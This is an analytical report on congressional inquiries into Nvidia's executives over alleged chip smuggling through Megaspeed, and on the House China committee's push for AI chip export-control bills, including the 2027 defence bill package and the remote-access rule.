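Huang made a narrower concession in the transcript. He dropped his general denial of smuggling but did not admit that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, had smuggled anything. Asked whether smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips to China, he answered, "I see reports of it. And I'm not denying it." He later told Khanna, "I believe Megaspeed did not divert chips to China", as quoted in IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026).

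Huang said Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of smuggling. According to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), he had learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and he did not know why. He also said the supply chain had "too many points of leakages", since other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers before they reach a data centre. This plausibly explains how smuggling could happen without Nvidia's help, but it also means that a site visit that finds no smuggling offers limited reassurance.

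Huang confirmed that he believed Nvidia's Blackwell chips had gone to Megaspeed in Singapore. When staff asked whether Nvidia supported Chinese laboratories that trained models on Blackwells, he said he had "no direct knowledge". He added that Chinese companies could use American cloud providers in Southeast Asia, and that those providers had Blackwells. Using chips through a cloud provider is remote access rather than smuggling.

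#### Devices and security clearance

The majority's first summary stated that Alice Huang had "unmonitored access" to Huang's devices at least once. In the transcript, Huang first said he did not believe she had. Staff then asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in, or stepped out of, a room where she could have reached the devices. He said he had, in Shanghai, and believed it was in 2024. The devices, a PC and a smartphone, contained nonpublic information about Nvidia's business.

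This shows that she had an opportunity, but not that she opened the devices or copied anything. The chairs used more careful wording when they released the transcript. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) described her as someone who "could have had access". Huang denied sharing sensitive information with her, according to Raw Story's *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (2026). He said the thought that she might be a spy had "never crossed" his mind, and that she had not lobbied him on export controls.

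He was less sure about his security clearance. He believed he had held one during the relationship, as Stanciuc reported, but was "not certain" which kind. He did not recall telling the government about his contact with Alice Huang or being briefed on the obligations that came with the clearance.

The chairs counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", and accused Huang of "willful blindness". The totals alone prove little, because a chief executive cannot be expected to remember every customer's details. But Megaspeed was a customer worth billions, and according to the majority's summary, Huang did not know what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it, despite having almost four weeks to prepare.

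#### The price of H200 sales

In the interview, Huang also described how the administration set its terms for H200 sales to China. He testified that Trump had asked for 50% of the revenue. Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%. Huang said it would have been very difficult for Nvidia to make a profit at 50%.

Meeks asked about Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom, which came a month before Trump allowed the sales. Huang said the two were unrelated. He also said he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any with the president. If he did, investigators may have to look for copies in government records.

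### Teter's answers

Teter's interview lasted more than nine hours, and he answered more fully than Huang. The table compares what the two men told the committees, according to the chairs, Meeks and NPR.

| Subject | Huang | Teter |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible for export compliance | Teter | Not really him, in Meeks's account |
| Devices for trips to China | Took his own laptop and phone | Takes loaned devices |
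| The block on sales to Megaspeed | Learned of it afterwards | Ordered it in October 2025 |
| Conversations about Megaspeed | Had discussed the company with Teter but did not recall the details | Understood that executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" |

Mast said Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, according to *Nvidia Lawyer ‘Absolutely’ Contradicted Jensen Huang* (2026), a Newsweek story. Only the first difference in the table is a direct contradiction. It is also the most important, because it leaves nobody at the top of Nvidia accepting responsibility for export compliance.

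#### Contact with investigators

The most serious part of Teter's testimony concerned the government's investigation of Megaspeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) gives this sequence of events in 2025:

1. Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. They discussed Singapore's investigation.
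2. Teter learned of the meeting by email and, probably within days, spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer himself.
3. Shortly afterwards he raised the matter with Kessler, who directed him to BIS's enforcement officials.
4. Teter asked those officials about the Megaspeed investigation. They replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing case.

A supplier has a legitimate reason to ask whether a big customer is under investigation, since it may need to stop selling to that customer. Teter did block Megaspeed that October. But he made his inquiry after Megaspeed's own representatives had brought the problem to Nvidia, and any answer could have helped them. When the committees asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". Mast said Teter had not known about the relationship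 at the time. The officials' reply suggests that Teter learned little, and his testimony does not establish Huang's motive.

Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would be a tiny fraction of Megaspeed's purchases, but site visits are most likely to find small discrepancies. He said Nvidia might not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about its later block on companies linked to Alice Huang. If it did not, the blocked companies could have kept buying through those manufacturers.

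#### Chinese customers and the H200 conditions

Around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter the government's proposed security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu. He combined the companies' suggested edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies.

The majority headed this "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write U.S. National Security Conditions", which presents as fact the Pentagon's allegation that China's military backs Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The majority also did not identify any edit that the government accepted, so "helped write" goes further than its evidence. Still, regulators do not usually ask a seller to speak for the foreign buyers that their security conditions are meant to restrain. Kessler, whom the chairs had asked to appear, is the person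 best placed to explain the decision.

Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to route H200 sales through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. When the committees mentioned reports that these might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. It matters because the H200 rule bans military use, and a chip sold legally to a Chinese internet company could still end up with the armed forces.

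### Reactions

Moolenaar and Mast had different impressions of Teter's interview. Mast told reporters that Teter "knew all the answers", even if the answers revealed poor security. Moolenaar said Teter could not give "straight answers" on export compliance and had never heard of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The Select Committee on the CCP published Moolenaar's statement, in which he also referred to "the Alice Huang smuggling ring", although the investigations have not established that such a ring existed.

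Moolenaar also accused Nvidia of a "secret agreement" with the Chinese Communist Party. He said Nvidia had won approval for its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, by promising not to move critical technology to the United States. Chinese competition regulators had to approve that deal, and they commonly attach conditions to mergers. Such a promise would be a legitimate concern for Congress, but it has no direct bearing on whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

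The two chairs had agreed on a milder line by the time they released Teter's transcript. In *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), they said they "appreciated Tim Teter's candor" but had "real questions on whether NVIDIA maintained basic export control compliance systems".

Huang told the committees he believed Nvidia had "complied with all applicable export control and national security laws". After Teter's interview, Nvidia announced new measures to strengthen its safeguards and said the testimony reflected its commitment to a partnership with government.

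The company's board concluded that Huang posed no security risk, but his testimony raises a question about how independent that finding was. He said he had told the directors that the Trump administration was willing to reassure them on this point, an offer that came out of a phone call with Vice President JD Vance. He also said the government had never debriefed him about Alice Huang, so it is unclear what officials could have based that reassurance on. Teter told the committees he had "personal feelings" about the reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him.

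On 4 December Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that its investigation of Huang's actions had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. Nvidia also delayed its quarterly filings. The disclosure supports the criticism of Nvidia's management but is not evidence of smuggling.

Democrats shared much of the Republicans' criticism. Meeks said Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. Khanna pressed Huang on his lack of a successor and asked how Nvidia could keep a president from feeling that the AI industry depended on one man. But Democrats also asked about the administration's role in the affair, as Meeks had when he raised the ballroom donation. When Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said a main question was "why our government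 let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Moolenaar and Mast called for further investigation on 7 December. If Meeks takes over the Foreign Affairs Committee in January, he could call Kessler to testify and ask for the Commerce Department's records on Megaspeed and the H200 conditions.

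## Chip export controls: what the committee sought and what it got

The committee had been asking for tighter chip controls for three years when it questioned Nvidia's executives. It has had some success. The Commerce Department now restricts remote access to advanced chips, and leaders in Congress have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but not Moolenaar's own proposal, the SCALE Act.

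### From a trade strategy to a list of bills

In December 2023, under Gallagher, the committee published a bipartisan strategy for economic competition with China. It contained nearly 150 recommendations, according to Mayer Brown's *US House Committee Proposes Reset to US* (2023), and chips were one subject among many. The committee wanted more money for BIS, on condition that the bureau reform itself. It also asked for a rule to stop foreign militaries from using American chips through cloud services, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Select Committee's Report on Economic Competition with China*.

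In October 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi released the committee's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on the machines used to make chips. It uses sales data that investigators obtained from five companies that supply 80–85% of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The five sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their total revenue. Their top customers included five Chinese chip companies on US restriction lists.

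The committee did not accuse any of the toolmakers of breaking the law. The United States bars sales of many machines only to named Chinese companies, so other buyers in China can still order them. The committee also found that non-American toolmakers had sold more to restricted Chinese companies as the United States tightened its rules on American toolmakers. It therefore recommended bans covering all of China, and an effort to get Japan and the Netherlands to adopt matching restrictions. If they refused, the committee said, the United States should apply its own rules to their machines, which contain chips made with American technology.

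This is some of the committee's best evidence, because it comes from the sellers' own accounts. It shows that controls aimed at named companies leave large gaps. But the totals include machines for ordinary chips, so they do not measure how much the sales helped Chinese AI.

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 16 April 2026, covered chips, tools, cloud services and distillation together and recommended bills for Congress to pass. One of its examples was ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, which was reportedly using about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips in Malaysia. As in the DeepSeek report, the title is stronger than the text, where the committee explained that it was using "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that included conduct the law does not clearly forbid.

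### The H20 decision and the rolling threshold

The committee supported the Trump administration's decision in April 2025 to require licences for the H20, and later hinted that it deserved some credit. The committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* says the ban "closely followed" its DeepSeek report. Nvidia had already disclosed the licence requirement on 15 April, the day before the committee published the report, and said the government had informed the company on 9 April. Members may have lobbied officials privately, but the published report cannot have prompted the decision.

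The administration reversed the ban in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played down the change by saying that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. Moolenaar replied in a letter to Lutnick that this was "the wrong comparison". He argued that the right comparison was with the chips China could make for itself in large numbers, and the H20 was better than those. He asked Commerce to set its limit slightly above Chinese capability (letter of 18 July, on the site of the House Select Committee on China).

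He developed this into a "rolling technical threshold" in a second letter, dated 25 August, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also published. It would work like this:

1. Each year, US intelligence agencies estimate the best AI chip that China can make at a commercially relevant scale.
2. BIS allows exports of chips that are at most marginally better. It compares them on total processing performance, performance density, the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth.
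3. BIS also adds up China's computing power, both home-made and imported, and uses licences to keep it at or below 10% of the American total.

Moolenaar wrote that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million. On those figures, if all chips were equally powerful, a 10% cap would allow China 1.4 million chips that year, of which 1.2 million could be imports. That is more than the roughly 880,000 H200-class chips that BIS had approved for Chinese-linked buyers by May 2026. The comparison is rough because chips differ in power and because the 14 million figure, which comes from a 2024 source, can only have been a forecast. Still, the cap was looser than it sounds, and most of the restriction would have come from the limit on each chip's performance.

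Moolenaar introduced the idea as a bill, the SCALE Act (U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8306* (2026)), on 15 April 2026. It drops the 10% cap and replaces "marginal" with a number. Companies could export chips with up to 110% of the performance of those China already makes at scale, and "at scale" could mean enough to meet at least 25% of China's annual demand, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*.

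The definition of "at scale" could make the bill strict. By May 2026, Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, had applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked companies. If that total reflects a year's demand, a Chinese chip would count only if factories made about 850,000 of them. Huawei's best chip would fall well short, so a weaker one would set the limit. Buyers may have asked for more chips than they needed, but demand would have to be less than a quarter of 3.4 million for 200,000 chips to qualify.

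In the August letter, Moolenaar also agreed with much of the administration's position. He accepted that selling some chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and he was willing to let them rent computing power up to the same threshold. By April 2026, however, the committee wanted to use a licence requirement to end Chinese companies' cloud access to controlled chips.

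### The H200 and the leaders' positions

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales was a bigger step than reopening sales of the H20, because the H200 is much more powerful. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported concern in the House that officials might not enforce the conditions strictly. The January rule limited total shipments of each chip to half of its US sales. Khawam (2026) calculated in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that this could still give China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026.

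Moolenaar opposed the sales on the grounds that Chinese AI companies give their models to the military. Khanna, his new Democratic counterpart, was less opposed. In February 2026 he told reporters that the United States should not sell China Blackwells or Nvidia's next line, Rubin, but that he was open to sales of older chips once America had "a two-year, three-year advantage", as Nellis reported for Reuters. Khanna did not endorse the H200 decision. He talked about chips for refrigerators and dishwashers, whereas the H200 is built for data centres.

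| Leader | Position on chips for China |
|---|---|
| Mike Gallagher | Led the 2023 strategy, which sought a stronger BIS and limits on military use of American chips through the cloud |
| John Moolenaar | Would allow chips slightly better than those China makes at scale; opposes H200 sales |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Co-sponsored a 2025 bill that would have blocked H200 sales; co-led the report on chipmaking tools |
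| Ro Khanna | Open to older chips, including the H200's generation; opposes Blackwell and Rubin sales |

Khanna's test depends on how far ahead American technology is, so he would allow better chips as Nvidia releases new ones, while Moolenaar would allow better chips only when Chinese factories improved. If American chips keep advancing faster than Chinese ones, Khanna's policy would become steadily more permissive than Moolenaar's.

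Moolenaar has been quick to praise the administration when it tightens the rules. In June 2026, the administration blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. In a statement of support published by the committee, Moolenaar presented the SCALE Act as a complement to Trump's AI plan.

### The four main bills

**The GAIN AI Act** would have barred companies from selling advanced chips to buyers from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while American demand for those chips was unmet. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed it. Moolenaar unveiled a House version on 31 October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill aims to protect America's leadership in AI chips*. The Senate passed the measure, but negotiators dropped it from that year's final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

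**The AI Overwatch Act** would give Congress a say in chip sales. Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, wrote it, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to Khawam, that version sorted chips into two groups. Commerce would have to refuse every licence to sell the most powerful chips, such as Blackwells, to China and other countries of concern. For chips such as the H200, it would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale, so that Congress could pass a resolution to stop it. To prevent another H20, the bill would also ban sales of new chips designed to fall just below the top limit.

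The notification rule copies the one for arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, but none has blocked a sale, because the president can veto them. Notice still makes sales public and gives members time to bargain. But the ban on the most powerful chips matters more, because it would take away the president's discretion.

**The Chip Security Act** is aimed at smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House version, with Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi as co-sponsors. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips had been diverted, such as location software or periodic inspections. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think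 tank that supports it.

**The MATCH Act**, which covers chipmaking tools, would give allies 150 days to show progress in aligning their controls with US ones, after which Commerce would apply US rules to their companies' products (FDD, 2026). It would also restrict the servicing of machines already in China. Its main features match what the committee recommended six months earlier in its report on toolmakers. This is the strongest evidence that the committee influenced a bill, although the resemblance alone does not prove where the idea came from.

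The table separates the committee's own contribution from its endorsements, and adds Moolenaar's SCALE Act for comparison.

| Bill | The Select Committee's part | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Moolenaar introduced a House version | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Endorsed Mast's bill in April 2026 | In the agreed 2027 defence package |
| Chip Security Act | Both leaders co-sponsored the House bill; the committee had called for location checks in April 2025 | In the agreed 2027 defence package |
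| MATCH Act | Recommended similar measures in October 2025; endorsed the bill in April 2026 | In the agreed 2027 defence package |
| SCALE Act | Moolenaar wrote and introduced it | Not among the three bills in the package |

### The 2027 defence bill

In July 2026 senators added the three surviving bills to the National Defense Authorization Act through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble. The senators also shortened the proposed ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months, according to the press report in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, so negotiators had to settle a joint text. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three measures.

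Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker the negotiators needed to agree. He signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include the bills in the defense bill, and Bloomberg reported that they expected to release the text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). They had not released it by 4 December, and Trump had not publicly endorsed the measures.

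As Faisal describes it, the negotiated package covers Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which the earlier bills did not. It also softens the rules on servicing. ASML and others would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas an earlier draft had banned such servicing outright.

The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because the administration already does not allow those sales. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, promotes the ban as a way to write Trump's own policy into law. But the ban would also stop Trump from changing his mind, as he did over the H20 and the H200. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, shared a post that described the bill as an attack on presidential authority and replied, "Correct." If the 18-month ban began in December 2026, it would end in June 2028,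 about seven months before Trump leaves office. A two-year ban would have covered nearly all of his remaining term.

### Remote access and checks on customers

Commerce met one of the committee's oldest requests on 16 November 2026, when it issued a rule to block Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely. Moolenaar called it "an important step" (the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The committee had asked for limits on cloud access in December 2023 and repeated the request in its April 2025 and April 2026 reports.

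The committee can fairly claim to have kept attention on the issue, but the timing suggests that other pressures mattered too. Commerce acted four days after Jensen Huang resigned amid the Megaspeed affair, which had drawn attention to remote access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then cited the new rule as a reason not to add restrictions, saying, "The proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

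The committee also asked for stricter rules on factories such as TSMC's, which make chips that other companies design. It wrote in its April 2026 report that TSMC had produced nearly three million components for Sophgo, a Chinese company, and that they ended up in Huawei's AI processors. A January 2025 rule requires chipmakers to check such customers more carefully, but it exempts some chips with fewer transistors or without high-bandwidth memory. The committee wants BIS to remove those exemptions because a designer can stay below the limits and still produce a powerful AI chip. Moolenaar raised chipmakers' checks on their customers again in an August 2026 letter.

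### Objections from industry, Beijing and other critics

The main argument against tighter controls is that they hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. Sacks argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving Huawei and its rivals a protected market. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to keep chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from sales of less advanced chips to China, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

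Moolenaar replies that Chinese chipmakers cannot fill the gap soon because they make too few chips. The committee also notes that Beijing set targets for self-sufficiency in 2015, long before the broad controls. Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association has described imports as a way "to catch up better". The targets and Wei's remark are strong evidence against the idea that sales will persuade China to give up on its own chips, but they also weaken Moolenaar's argument that limited sales would keep China dependent. Beijing has told companies to pause their H200 orders, so it can limit that dependence when it wants to.

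In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act could disrupt trade well beyond AI, since the machines it covers make chips for many other products. China has an obvious interest in the outcome, as do Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose sales under the American rules.

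Other critics think the bills are too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the version approved in March allows "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Commerce could also skip inspections altogether by choosing a different method. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, thought a year was too long to wait for the requirement. The bill's text supports the point about inspections. The year is a maximum, though, and companies can move sooner. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors.

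### Do the controls limit Chinese AI?

Export controls have succeeded most clearly with chipmaking machines. Since 2019 the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced lithography systems, which print the finest features on chips, out of China. According to the committee, China still could not make 5-nanometre chips at scale in April 2026. But Washington let most Chinese factories buy older lithography machines, and China's share of ASML's sales of these older machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

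There is also good evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing power. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at no more than 20%, mainly because of the shortage. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed because of persistent technical problems, according to a Financial Times report that Moolenaar cited. ByteDance's use of Blackwells in Malaysia suggests that the controls pushed some work abroad but did not stop it.

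It is harder to say how much of the shortage comes from American policy. By May 2026, BIS had approved about a quarter of the H200-class chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, but approval did not guarantee delivery. Nvidia described its shipments as "limited" and stopped them in November. Beijing had also held up purchases, so its own decisions caused some of the shortage.

Chinese companies have also built good models despite the shortage, and they lead in open-weight models. The committee says that scarce chips pushed Chinese developers towards smaller, more efficient models, and that distillation and rented American chips helped them keep up. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that controls on chip sales can slow Chinese developers without keeping them far behind. The committee's claim that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western supplies is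 much stronger than this evidence supports.
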